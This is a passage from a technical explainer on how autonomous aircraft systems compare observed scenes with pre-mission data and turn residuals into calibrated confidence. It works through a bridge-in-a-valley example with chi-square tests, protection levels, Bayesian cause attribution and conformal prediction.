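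The computer can also compare the shift with the expected navigation error. In the earlier example, the position and heading errors together had a spread of √(0.8² + 1.6²) = 1.8 pixels, so a shift of 40 pixels is far too large to accept as an ordinary correction. But if jamming cuts off satellite positioning for several minutes, the spread might grow to 40 pixels, and navigation error could then explain the same shift. The software can also remove the difference altogether if it is allowed to stretch and bend parts of the scene separately, because it can then move the bridge back to its old position while leaving the road where it is.

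### Four measures

For a radar altimeter, the simplest measure is the mean absolute difference between two height profiles:

D = (1/n) Σ |hᵢ − mᵢ|

where hᵢ is the terrain height at point i according to the altimeter (the aircraft's altitude minus the reading) and mᵢ is the stored height. In the following example, the aircraft measures five heights, one per map cell. The table compares them with the stored heights at the aircraft's true position and with those one cell further along.

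| Point | Measured height (m) | Stored height, true position (m) | Difference (m) | Stored height, one cell off (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 900 | 1 | 904 | 3 |
| 2 | 903 | 904 | 1 | 915 | 12 |
| 3 | 917 | 915 | 2 | 931 | 14 |
| 4 | 930 | 931 | 1 | 940 | 10 |
| 5 | 941 | 940 | 1 | 942 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 1.2 | | 8.0 |

Terrain-matching systems, including those in cruise missiles, find their position by searching for the offset that gives the smallest difference between the two scenes. The same search can be used to check whether the best offset agrees with the navigation system. If no offset gives a small difference, the error is more likely to be in the map, the altimeter or the altitude than in the horizontal position.

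A constant error in altitude can distort this measure. If the aircraft's altitude estimate is 6 metres too high, all five measured heights rise by 6 metres. The mean difference becomes 6.4 metres at the true position and 5.2 metres one cell away, so the wrong position fits better. Subtracting each profile's average height before comparing them corrects this, giving differences of 1.1 and 4.8 metres whatever the altitude error. But the check then cannot detect an altitude error, or a map whose heights are all too low by the same amount. As with registration, correcting for an error also hides any real difference that has the same effect.

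Normalised cross-correlation applies the same idea to images. For two patches with brightness values aᵢ and bᵢ, and averages ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from 1 for a perfect match, through 0 for no relationship, to −1 for a match with light and dark reversed. Suppose five pixels in a row cross the river and a distant bridge, with anticipated values of 40, 40, 120, 40 and 40. If the evening light is half as strong as anticipated, the camera records 20, 20, 60, 20 and 20, and r is still 1. But if the bridge also appears one pixel further along, the camera records 20, 20, 20, 60 and 20, and r falls to −0.25. For thin objects, a misalignment of one pixel can therefore look as bad as a missing object.

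The score r stays the same when the whole patch brightens or dims evenly, or when its contrast rises or falls. Haze and exposure therefore have little effect on it, but a field that fire has darkened evenly scores the same as an untouched one, except in patches that include the field's edge. Moving shadows lower r because they darken only part of a patch. In infrared, a bridge that was warmer than the water during the survey may be colder during the mission, which puts r near −1 although nothing has moved. If the bridge is gone and the water is calm, the patch has almost no variation left to correlate, so r depends mostly on noise.

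The size of the area compared also matters. A bridge 100 metres long and 10 metres wide covers at most 1,000 pixels at 2 kilometres, out of perhaps 3 million in the image. If its disappearance changes each of those pixels by 100 brightness levels, the mean absolute difference over the whole image rises by only about 0.03 levels. To detect the loss of a single bridge, the system has to compare the scenes in small windows or give more weight to the places that matter to the mission.

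For landmarks, the usual measure is reprojection error, the distance in the image between the predicted and the detected position:

e = √( (u − û)² + (v − v̂)² )

where û and v̂ are the column and row that the camera equation predicts and u and v are those that the software finds. If one end of the bridge is 12 pixels to the right of its predicted position and 5 pixels below it, the error is 13 pixels. The inputs are the landmark's stored position, the pose of the camera and its calibration, and the software also has to match each detection with the right landmark. If it confuses two similar road junctions, the error can be large when nothing has changed.

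Reprojection error is also much more sensitive to sideways movement than to movement along the line of sight. For a camera 350 metres above the river and 2 kilometres from the bridge, moving the bridge 40 metres sideways shifts it by 40 pixels in the image, while moving it 40 metres further away shifts it by only about 7. A second view from another direction, or a laser range, would show movement along the line of sight better.

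Object lists need a measure that can handle objects with no counterpart. One option is to pair the objects in the two lists and charge a fixed cost for each one left over:

C = Σ dᵢⱼ + c (M + N)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the objects in each pair, M is the number of anticipated objects that the software didn't find, N is the number of observed objects that nobody anticipated, and c is the cost of leaving one unmatched. The computer looks for the pairing with the lowest total, which the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every combination. It should pair only objects of compatible types, so that a truck can't stand in for a bridge.

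Suppose the anticipated list has a bridge and a barn, and the observed list has a bridge 40 metres downstream, a barn 3 metres from its stored position, and a truck. With c set to 30 metres, pairing the bridges adds 40 to the total, less than the 60 for leaving both unmatched. The total is 40 + 3 + 30 = 73, and the computer reports that the bridge has moved. With c set to 15, leaving both bridges unmatched adds 30, which is less than the 40 for pairing them. The total is 30 + 3 + 15 = 48, and the computer reports one missing bridge and one new bridge. The choice of c can therefore affect how an operator responds to the same scenes, because "moved" suggests an error in position while "missing" suggests an attack. The penalty for an unmatched object can also vary by type, since a missing bridge matters more than a missing truck.

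*ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) addresses a similar question for road maps, where an annotator can describe a widened lane as one edited lane or as a deleted lane plus a new one. It allows deletions and insertions only when the connections between lanes have changed. Under a comparable rule for the valley, a bridge might count as the same bridge if it still carries the same road.

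### Comparing photographs through a 3D model

The Astrobee researchers used FastCD (Fast Change Detection), which projects one new photograph through a stored 3D model to predict the next. Palazzolo and Stachniss (*Change Detection in 3D Models Based on Camera Images*) designed it to run fast enough for a mobile robot. Taneja (*City Scale Change Detection*, 2013) had already applied the same principle to a whole city.

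If a truck is in the supposedly empty field, the stored model has only bare ground there, so the projection puts the truck's pixels on the ground behind it. The truck then produces two marks in the comparison, one where it really is and one where the projection has wrongly put it. Comparing the same photograph with several neighbours resolves the ambiguity, because the mark at the true location stays put while the false one moves. FastCD scales each comparison from 0 to 1 and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

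Dₜ = Π Dₛ→ₜ

where Dₛ→ₜ is the difference between photograph t and photograph s after projection. Only places that differ in every comparison keep a high value. A disadvantage of multiplication is that one comparison that happens to agree, perhaps because the truck is the same colour as the grass, can erase a real change. The software then filters out small regions and triangulates the rest to estimate where in three dimensions the change is.

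Palazzolo and Stachniss tested the method on four sets of images, with five photographs per sequence. It located the changes in all four, though it split a playhouse made of differently coloured wooden pieces into several separate changes. Processing five photographs took an average of 10.7 seconds on a laptop when the software allowed for errors in camera position. An older method needed about a minute for each changed region but outlined the changes more precisely.

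FastCD would be harder to use from an aircraft at long range. With the camera 350 metres above the field, a ray that grazes the top of a truck 3 metres high and 2 kilometres away hits the ground about 17 metres behind it. The predicted and actual positions of the truck's top differ by less than 1 pixel if the aircraft moves 100 metres sideways between photographs, and by about 4 pixels if it moves 500 metres. Even the larger difference is not much more than the 3-pixel spread of ordinary errors in the earlier example. The aircraft would need photographs from widely spaced positions, but it would get few of these while flying straight toward the field. A missing bridge might be even harder to detect, because the incorrectly projected pixels would show water, and calm water looks much the same from one place to another.

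### FastCD on the Astrobee robots

Dinkel and colleagues applied FastCD to images from the Astrobee robots described earlier, first in a ground laboratory. A robot called Bsharp floated on a nearly frictionless air bearing and surveyed the room five times. One survey provided the 3D model. Before the other four, the researchers placed objects at known locations, including a cargo bag, a crate, a cable and another Astrobee. The software discarded photographs taken after the robot had moved only a little, which reduced thousands of images to tens.

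FastCD marked most of its changes around the objects that the researchers had added, sometimes with several marks for one object. Using fewer than four comparisons per photograph produced more false alarms, and using more than four brought no improvement. Some false alarms appeared near the camera's position. The study was qualitative, with no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it is evidence that the method can find fairly large objects, but not of how reliably it does so.

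On the International Space Station, two robots, Bumble and Queen, each surveyed the Japanese module three times in its ordinary state. The module was too cluttered for the researchers to build a clean 3D model from the survey images, so they used the model from an Astrobee simulator. In one sequence of seven photographs, FastCD found a laptop and lights that were missing from the simulator's model. These objects may not have been moved recently, so the test is perhaps better evidence that FastCD can find gaps in its reference data.

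On the station, the robots mostly turned on the spot, which made their position estimates less accurate and increased the errors in change detection. The method also depends on good lighting, distinct visual features and enough overlap between photographs.

Dinkel and colleagues did all of this processing after the surveys, on recorded data. Comparing six photographs and locating the changes took about 2.5 seconds on a desktop processor, excluding the time to load the images. They expected the robot's own computer to take about ten times as long because it would be running other tasks at the same time. In 25 seconds, an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second would cover 1.5 kilometres, most of the distance to the bridge.

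More recent work returns to comparing photographs with rendered views. *From Pixels to Primitives* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting to look for changes between two visits on which the cameras followed different paths, as they would if a reconnaissance flight and a later mission took different routes. *Learning from Automatic 3D Gaussian Splatting Edits for Online Bayesian Scene Change* renders the old scene from the new camera position and compares both the colours and the meaning of what is shown, using features from a neural network. Comparing meaning can help when a shadow changes a road's colour but leaves it recognisable as a road. The software doesn't change the stored model during the comparison, so in the valley, a damaged bridge would not become part of the reference before anyone had noticed the damage.

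### Coherent change detection with radar

An imaging radar can reveal changes that are invisible in a photograph. For each pixel, it records the strength of the echo and its phase, which is the position of the returning wave within its cycle. If the wavelength is 3 centimetres, moving a stone 7.5 millimetres toward the radar shortens the echo's round trip by half a wavelength and reverses its phase. Tyres or digging can therefore leave a trace in the phase even when the strength of the echo stays the same.

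The comparison uses two radar images from almost the same flight path. Over a small window, their coherence is

γ = |Σ aᵢ bᵢ*| / √( Σ |aᵢ|² · Σ |bᵢ|² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are complex numbers that contain the strength and phase at each pixel, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. Undisturbed ground gives a value near 1. Ground that vehicles have churned up gives a lower value, because the phase changes differently from pixel to pixel.

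The formula resembles normalised cross-correlation, but the method needs a suitable earlier radar image instead of a prediction from a map. The two images have to line up to within a fraction of a pixel. Wind in the trees, rain on soil and moving water also reduce coherence. The method could therefore show that vehicles had crossed the dry field beside the road, but it would be of little use over the river. An operator also can't distinguish a tank from a tractor by the loss of coherence alone.

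### Learning to compare from examples

All the measures so far rely on people to decide which differences count. A neural network can learn to make that decision, given enough examples of matching and mismatched scenes. The largest body of relevant work is on high-definition driving maps, which record lanes, markings and crosswalks, and go out of date when road crews change the street.

Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, built the first public dataset of real changes of this kind. They searched thousands of hours of recordings from a fleet of self-driving cars and selected 1,043 short drives in six North American cities, each with the map the car carried at the time. More than 200 of the drives contain a real change to lanes or crosswalks, which human reviewers checked in three rounds. Changes are rare. Among map squares 30 metres across that the fleet visited regularly, about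 7 in 1,000 changed within five months in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

Because there were so few real changes, Lambert and Hays kept them for validation and testing, and trained on artificial ones. They took drives with correct maps and edited the maps in six ways, such as deleting a crosswalk, adding a bike lane or changing the colour of a lane marking. They then rendered each map from the camera's viewpoint, leaving out anything that laser ranging showed was hidden behind another object. The network was trained to detect whether the map matched the street by comparing this image with the photograph. Some versions also used software-generated labels for roads and markings. Lambert and Hays assumed that the car's position was accurate, so their results don't account for the registration errors that would occur in practice.

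Each score below is the average of the percentage of changed scenes and the percentage of unchanged scenes that the network classified correctly. Guessing would score 50.

| Network | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view: map, photograph and labels combined at the start | 84 | 72 |
| Camera view: map and photograph processed separately, then combined | 81 | 50 |
| View from above: map, photographs and labels combined at the start | 91 | 67 |
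| Camera view: map only, no photograph | 84 | 54 |

The most informative comparison is the map-only network, which scored 84 percent on artificial changes without seeing the street. It had learned to recognise edited maps by oddities such as asymmetrical crosswalks, much as Artan and colleagues look for unusual patches in a map. Real road changes don't leave such clues, and the network did little better than guessing on them. The same clues may explain some of the other networks' high scores on artificial changes.

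The network that processed the map and photograph separately also failed on real changes, recognising only 13 percent of them. Lambert and Hays suggest that combining the inputs at the start works better because the map and photograph are still aligned pixel by pixel. Their best version, trained with the map or the labels randomly withheld, scored 73 percent on real changes, recognising 72 percent of changed scenes and 74 percent of unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays judged this accuracy too low for use on a vehicle.

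A military developer would probably face a worse version of the same difficulty, because it would have few recordings of bridges before and after their destruction. If the developer trained a network by deleting bridges from maps, the network could learn to recognise the deletions, and a test set made the same way would not reveal the problem.

Wild and colleagues addressed this problem by editing maps by hand to reflect the structure of real road changes. They trained one version of their network on changes generated by scripted rules and another on the handmade changes. The network trained on scripted changes was 36.0 percentage points less accurate on real changes than on its own validation set. The drop was only 3.5 points for the network trained on handmade changes, so realistic training examples can remove most of the gap.

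But a small gap doesn't make the detector accurate. In one version, the average accuracy across insertions, deletions and changes to shape and markings was only about 65 percent. Average precision, which here measures whether the network finds map elements and draws them in the right place, was about 79 out of 100 for unchanged elements and about 9 for changed ones. Because most of any map is unchanged, a single average over the whole map had barely differed between good and bad training data. Wild and colleagues therefore score changed and unchanged parts separately. This would also be sensible for the valley, where the score for the whole scene could be excellent even if the bridge were gone.

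*SceneEdited* (2025) adds data for correcting a 3D map after changes have been detected. The dataset covers 73 kilometres of driving in more than 800 up-to-date scenes, with outdated 3D versions for comparison. The software labels changes in camera images by projecting changed points from the outdated scene into each image and using laser scans to remove points that are hidden or come from moving objects.

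Du and colleagues tested their change-detection system on added and deleted crosswalks from the dataset of Lambert and Hays. It scored 57.4 percent, against 54.1 percent for the original approach. It recognised more of the changed scenes, 48.9 percent compared with 40.0, but slightly fewer of the unchanged ones. The 54.1 percent is far below the 73 percent that Lambert and Hays reported for their best network, so the two tests are not directly comparable, and the newer result doesn't show an improvement on theirs.

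## Turning a difference into a stated confidence

Suppose the bridge in the valley appears 15 pixels to the right of its predicted position. At 2 kilometres, where the expected spread is 3.0 pixels, that is a difference of five standard deviations. At 500 metres the spread is about 7.5 pixels, and the same difference is only two. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), chance alone produces a difference of five standard deviations or more about once in 1.7 million measurements, and one of two or more about once in 22. A raw residual r therefore means nothing until the computer divides it by its expected spread σ:

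z = r / σ

The division also removes the units, so the computer can combine a shift in pixels with an error in terrain height.

### The chi-square test

To test several measurements at once, the computer squares the normalised residuals and adds them up:

T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Squaring stops errors to the left and right from cancelling. If the picture is right and the σ values are correct, each normalised residual has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its square averages 1, so T, the sum of n squares, averages n. If the errors are also Gaussian and independent, T follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. A designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and looks up the threshold that T would exceed at that rate if the picture were right. Navigation software commonly uses the same test to discard bad measurements. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation*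 (2024), for example, describes a cutoff that 99.7 percent of good measurements should pass.

In the valley, the aircraft might use four landmarks: the bridge, the road junction, the barn and the field corner. Each has a column and a row in the image, giving eight coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Suppose other instruments supply the aircraft's position and attitude without using these landmarks. If the picture is correct, T averages 8 and exceeds 26.1 in only 0.1 percent of comparisons. If the bridge has moved 15 pixels sideways, the shift adds (15/3)² = 25 to the average, raising it to 33.

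That is above the threshold, but T varies a lot from one comparison to the next, so the alarm sounds only about 72 percent of the time. If we knew in advance to test only the bridge's sideways position, we would detect the shift about 96 percent of the time at the same false-alarm rate, because the seven undisturbed coordinates add only noise.

These figures depend on the stated error sizes. If the true errors are 20 percent larger than the stated ones, every T is 1.2² = 1.44 times as large as it should be. A correct picture then triggers an alarm in about 2 percent of comparisons, twenty times as often as the designer intended.

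The Gaussian assumption matters most for large residuals. Student's t-distribution has a similar shape but produces extreme values more often. With five degrees of freedom and the same variance, it produces a residual of at least five standard deviations about once in 750 measurements, compared with once in 1.7 million for the Gaussian.

Independence is doubtful in the valley, because an error in heading moves every landmark in the same direction. Of the variance of 9 behind the 3-pixel spread, 3.2 comes from the aircraft's position and heading, which affect all landmarks at that distance alike. T still averages 8, but high values become more common. The usual remedy is to replace the separate σ values with a covariance matrix S, which also records how the errors vary together:

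T = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

This works if the designer knows which errors the landmarks share. An error that nobody has put into S can still distort the test.

### When the same landmarks determine the position

If jamming cuts off satellite positioning, the aircraft may have to work out its position and attitude from the landmarks. The software then adjusts six numbers, three for position and three for attitude, to make T as small as possible. Subtracting these six from the eight coordinates leaves two degrees of freedom, so the threshold for 0.1 percent false alarms falls to 13.8.

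The fit also absorbs part of any fault. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write the residual that remains after the fit as

r = (I − HH⁺)(v + f)

Here v is the ordinary error and f is the fault, both divided by the expected errors. The matrix H describes how the coordinates respond to small changes in the aircraft's pose, H⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and I is the identity matrix. HH⁺ extracts the part of an error that a change of pose could also produce. The fit turns that part into an error in position or attitude, and only the rest enters the test.

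With two of eight dimensions left, one quarter of the squared shift remains on average, or 25/4 ≈ 6. The table uses this average, but the exact share depends on how the landmarks are arranged and which coordinate has shifted.

| | Pose known independently | Pose fitted to the four landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 8 | 2 |
| Average T with a correct picture | 8 | 2 |
| Threshold for 0.1 percent false alarms | 26.1 | 13.8 |
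| Average T after a 15-pixel shift | 33 | about 8 |
| Chance of an alarm after the shift | about 72 percent | about 15 percent |

The lower threshold doesn't make up for the lost information. Some faults, however large, leave no residual because a different pose would explain them perfectly, as with the rebuilt bridge.

### The runway study

An earlier study by the same group, at Stanford University and an Airbus subsidiary, tested this kind of check on an aircraft approaching a runway. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find the runway's four corners in a camera image. The corners' true positions are already known, so they serve the same purpose as the pre-mission data. As in the valley example, the software fits six pose parameters to eight coordinates.

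The network produces a coarse heat map for each corner. The software converts the map into probabilities and uses them to compute a weighted average position, which can fall between pixels. On a public dataset of runway images cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, three versions of the network had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. With a conventional output layer, the errors ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

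For every coordinate, the network also predicts a standard deviation. Nobody can label an image with its correct uncertainty, so the network has to learn it from its own mistakes. Valentin and colleagues trained it with the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that depends on how probable the network's prediction made the true answer. For one Gaussian coordinate, leaving out a constant, it is

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

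where y is the true position, μ the predicted position and σ the predicted standard deviation. Suppose the prediction is 4 pixels off. If the network predicted σ = 1, the penalty is 8.0. For σ = 4 it is 1.9, and for σ = 20 it is 3.0. Understating the error is costly because of the first term, and overstating it is costly because of the second. Over many images, the lowest penalty comes from predicting errors of the size that actually occurs. The network can therefore learn to give larger uncertainties for images in which the corners are hard to find.

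To detect wrong predictions, Valentin and colleagues adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which aircraft use to check satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position and clock error from its measured distances to several satellites. If it has more measurements than unknowns, it can check whether the measurements agree. For example, a satellite with a faulty clock gives a distance that doesn't fit the position calculated from the other satellites.

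In the landing system, the runway corners take the place of the satellites. The software finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners, giving more weight to those with small stated errors. From that pose it projects the known corners back into the image, measures how far they fall from the predictions, and normalises the differences to calculate T. If T exceeds the threshold from the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, the software rejects the whole set of corners. The printed pseudocode instead rejects a result when its probability density is high, which would throw out the best fits, so it is better to implement the test as described here.

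The check doesn't need the aircraft's true position, so it can run during a landing. When Valentin and colleagues applied it to ordinary predictions on the validation images, the distribution of T closely matched the theoretical curve.

They then simulated a mistake that the network had made on one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They kept the network's predictions but moved the reference points for the far end 184 metres back, so that no aircraft position could fit both the near and far corners. The resulting values of T were clearly separated from the ordinary ones.

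This is good evidence that the check can catch a large geometrical mistake, but weaker evidence about smaller ones, because the test used only one size of error and Valentin and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They also say the system needs further testing on real-world images.

The stated errors were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. They consider slight overstatement safer because, in their view, it keeps the check sensitive to faults. But overstatement seems to make the alarm less sensitive. In the valley, raising σ from 3.0 to 3.6 pixels reduces the contribution of a 15-pixel shift from 25 to about 17, so the alarm would miss the shift more often. Overstating the error is safer for the position estimate, because other software then gives the camera less weight.

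The check also gets worse as the errors in the four corners become more correlated. If the network shifts all the corners to where a different pose would put them, the fit can be perfect even though the position is wrong.

### How wrong the position can be without an alarm

Bruvik and colleagues extended the landing study to calculate a protection level, a bound on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability even if the test has missed a fault. Pilots or software compare this bound with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the current operation. If the bound exceeds the limit, the aircraft has to navigate by other means, even if no alarm has sounded. Costello and Xu's limits similarly depended on the decision being made.

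To calculate the bound, the software takes each corner that might be faulty and finds the direction of error that would move the estimated pose furthest while leaving the smallest residual. It then works out how large an error in that direction could be before the test would probably catch it. The protection level is the largest resulting pose error plus a margin for ordinary noise.

In a simulated approach, the camera was 1 kilometre from the runway and the errors were 1 pixel. Using the runway's four corners, the bound on the position along the flight path was more than 400 metres. With 30 points along the runway's edges, it fell below 26 metres. At 2 kilometres, the four corners gave a bound of more than 700 metres, which fell to less than 140 metres if another instrument supplied the attitude. A reconnaissance aircraft with only a few landmarks would probably also benefit from more landmarks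 and a good independent measurement of attitude.

The weak point is the assumed frequency of faults. Satellite operators have long records of failures, but no comparable record exists for neural networks that find runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner fails independently in 1 of 10,000 images. With their other settings, this allows the test to miss about 1 fault in 80. If corners fail more often than the assumed 1 in 10,000 images, the protection levels are too small.

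### Testing the stated errors

The most direct test of calibration is coverage. Engineers take many predictions with known true answers, draw a region around each that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, and count how often it does. They repeat this for other percentages, because a model can be well calibrated at 90 percent but not at 99 percent.

A model that gives every landmark the same average uncertainty can have nearly correct coverage overall without distinguishing a clear image from a hazy one. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, therefore use two tests besides coverage. They group predictions by stated uncertainty and check whether the actual errors grow with it. They also rank the normalised residuals by size and compare them with the values theory predicts at each rank, which shows whether extreme errors are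 too common.

Their software adds uncertainty estimates to a network already trained to find points in images. On everyday photographs of people, they compared Gaussian predictions with predictions from Student's t-distribution. The Gaussian coverage was wrong by about 6 percentage points on average, and the t-distribution's by 0.6 points or less. Some of the extreme errors came from confusing a person's left and right legs, which puts a knee or an ankle in the wrong place. Confusing two similar road junctions would have the same effect in the valley, and a Gaussian threshold would underestimate how often such errors happen.

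On images of runways, the Gaussian predictions fitted well. Klushyn and colleagues suggest this is because runways vary less than people do and hide fewer of their own points from the camera. But in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, the network failed on several images, and its stated uncertainty didn't consistently increase. Calibration had not prepared it for fog. A military aircraft might do well in calibration flights at home and then meet smoke, snow or a damaged landscape, so coverage measured before the mission is weak evidence of coverage in those conditions.

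An aircraft can continue part of this testing in flight, because T depends only on predictions and measurements. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that a test of position error requires the true position. Engineers can therefore run that test only in simulation or with an external reference. The average of T divided by the number of coordinates should be close to 1. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), a higher value means that the stated errors are too small or that the estimates are biased, and a lower value means that the stated errors are too large. If T for the four landmarks averages 12 instead of 8, the ratio is 1.5, so the true errors may be about 22 percent larger than stated, or the whole map may be slightly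 out of place.

This average is misleading if the software has already discarded the largest residuals. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against applying the usual interpretation to the measurements that remain. If T has two degrees of freedom and the software rejects the highest 5 percent of values, the average of the rest is about 1.7 instead of 2, even when every stated error is correct. An engineer who looked only at accepted measurements might conclude that the stated errors were too large and reduce them, which would cause more false alarms.

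### From an unlikely residual to a probable cause

With eight degrees of freedom and a correct picture, T reaches 33 in about 6 of 100,000 comparisons. This figure is a p-value, the probability of a residual at least this large if the picture is right. People easily mistake it for the probability that the picture is right. To calculate that, the computer also needs the probability of such a residual if the picture is wrong, and the probability, before the comparison, that the picture was wrong.

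The likelihood ratio supplies the first of these. It compares how well two explanations predict the same measurement:

LR = p(r | bridge has moved) / p(r | bridge has not moved)

Suppose that rebuilt bridges in this sector end up to the left or right of the old site with a spread of 40 metres, or 40 pixels at 2 kilometres. For a difference of 15 pixels, the ratio is about 19,000, which is very strong evidence that the bridge has moved. For a difference of 6 pixels, it is about 0.55, which is slight evidence that the bridge hasn't moved, even though the p-value is below 5 percent and many scientists would call that significant. Six pixels is a rather large error for an undisturbed bridge, but a rebuilt bridge would usually be much further from the old site.

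With more than two explanations, the computer can use Bayes' rule:

P(causeⱼ | data) = P(data | causeⱼ) P(causeⱼ) / Σₖ P(data | causeₖ) P(causeₖ)

P(causeⱼ) is the prior, the probability of a cause before the comparison, and the left-hand side is the posterior, its probability afterwards. In the following example, the bridge appears 14 to 16 pixels to one side of its predicted position, and the other three landmarks appear where predicted. The priors and most of the likelihoods are invented for illustration.

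| Cause | Prior | Probability of this pattern | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong; ordinary errors | 95.5% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| The world has changed: a new bridge beside the old site | 0.5% | 4% | 11% |
| The pre-mission data were wrong | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| The aircraft is not where its navigation system puts it | 1% | 0.001% | less than 0.1% |
| A sensor has failed or software has misread the image | 2% | 5% | 55% |

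The comparison makes it almost certain that something is wrong. But the probability that the system's picture is wrong is only about 44 percent, because the most probable cause is a bad observation. The p-value of the sideways shift, less than one in a million, does not show this. A navigation error is very unlikely because it would have moved the other landmarks too.

The table also shows which measurement to take next. Suppose an infrared camera with separate software finds the bridge in the same place, which would happen 90 percent of the time if the bridge is there and 3 percent of the time if the first camera or its software made a mistake. The probability of a bad observation falls to 4 percent, and the probability that the picture is wrong rises to 96 percent. Another image from the first camera would be less useful, since the same software would probably repeat its mistake. Neither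 camera can distinguish a new bridge from a bad map entry.

Priors for most of these causes are hard to find. An intelligence officer may have some idea how often bridges change, but a detector's failure rate at a given place and time is mostly guesswork. Doubling the prior for a sensor or software error in the table to 4 percent would raise its posterior from 55 to about 71 percent. When errors in the picture are rare, the prior can matter more than the residual, so a system that reports these probabilities should also report the priors.

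### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a Gaussian distribution or any other particular shape. It uses residuals from earlier flights on which the picture was known to be right. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, give a compact version of the rule. With k calibration scores, sorted from smallest to largest, and an acceptable failure rate δ, the threshold C is the score in position

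p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new score R then satisfies

P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 1,000 scores and a failure rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. The threshold exists only if there are enough scores, at least 19 for a rate of 5 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent. Any measure of difference can serve as the score, such as a correlation coefficient with its sign reversed, the total mismatch between two object lists, or T.

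The guarantee requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Scores from similar flights on randomly chosen days might roughly satisfy this condition, but scores from summer training flights and a winter mission do not, because the winter scores are likely to be higher. Successive video frames are also a problem because each resembles the last, so a thousand frames from one flight contain much less information than one frame from each of a thousand flights.

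Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses short windows of video in which exchangeability approximately holds. For each frame, his software calculates the fraction of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, which is a p-value based on data instead of theory. It then combines the p-values in the window into a number that grows when many of them are small. In a simplified version, each p-value p multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the p-values are evenly distributed, the factor averages 1, so steady growth is a sign that the new frames differ from the calibration data.

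Koutsoukos tested the approach on airport images from Boeing, with aircraft and ground vehicles as the known objects and people as the unknown ones. The area under the curve was about 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen unknown object scored higher than a randomly chosen known one about 85 percent of the time. The test covered detection of unfamiliar inputs and did not compare observed scenes with anticipated ones.

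Balakrishnan and colleagues studied a case closer to scene comparison, a simulated factory in which cameras and radio tags both track the workers. Their software treats the two sensors as consistent if their positions for a worker stay within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second. Using 1,000 calibration samples, they concluded with at least 95 percent probability that, whenever the sensors agreed, the measured positions were within 80 centimetres of the true ones. Such a bound is harder to establish than a false-alarm rate. They could use conformal prediction to obtain it because the simulator supplied the workers' true positions, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the simulator.

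The 95 percent is also an average over all the situations in the calibration data. If nine-tenths of frames come from clear air and the rest from haze, a threshold that holds for 98 percent of the clear frames can hold for only 68 percent of the hazy ones and still average 95 percent. Engineers can set separate thresholds for clear air and haze, but each then needs its own calibration flights. And if every calibration score comes from a correct picture, the method controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many errors the check will miss.

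### Confidence in the mission

A commander probably cares more about whether the mission can continue than about the residual. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. Before a mission, engineers prove that the vehicle will be safe if certain assumptions hold. During the mission, software estimates the probability that those assumptions still hold. If the proof is sound, that estimate is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

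Suppose engineers have shown that the aircraft will clear the valley walls as long as its position error stays below 50 metres. If the system is 90 percent confident that the error is below that limit, and its confidence is well calibrated, the aircraft has at least a 90 percent chance of clearing the walls. The probability of a crash may be lower than 10 percent, because an aircraft with a 60-metre error may still clear them.

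Some assumptions matter only part of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues use the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. If it has detected an obstacle, the assumption that its detector never misses one is irrelevant for the moment, so doubts about it shouldn't lower the overall confidence. In the valley example, the confidence calculation could similarly leave out uncertainty about the barn's position once the aircraft no longer navigates by it.

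Combining confidence in several assumptions requires knowing how they depend on one another. If the system is 90 percent confident in both its position and its obstacle detector, the probability that both are right is 81 percent if the two are independent. It could be as high as 90 percent if they always fail together, or as low as 80 percent if they never do. A blurred image could easily affect both. Ruchkin and colleagues planned to learn such dependencies from training data and simulations, but their paper proposes the approach without testing it.

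## False alarms

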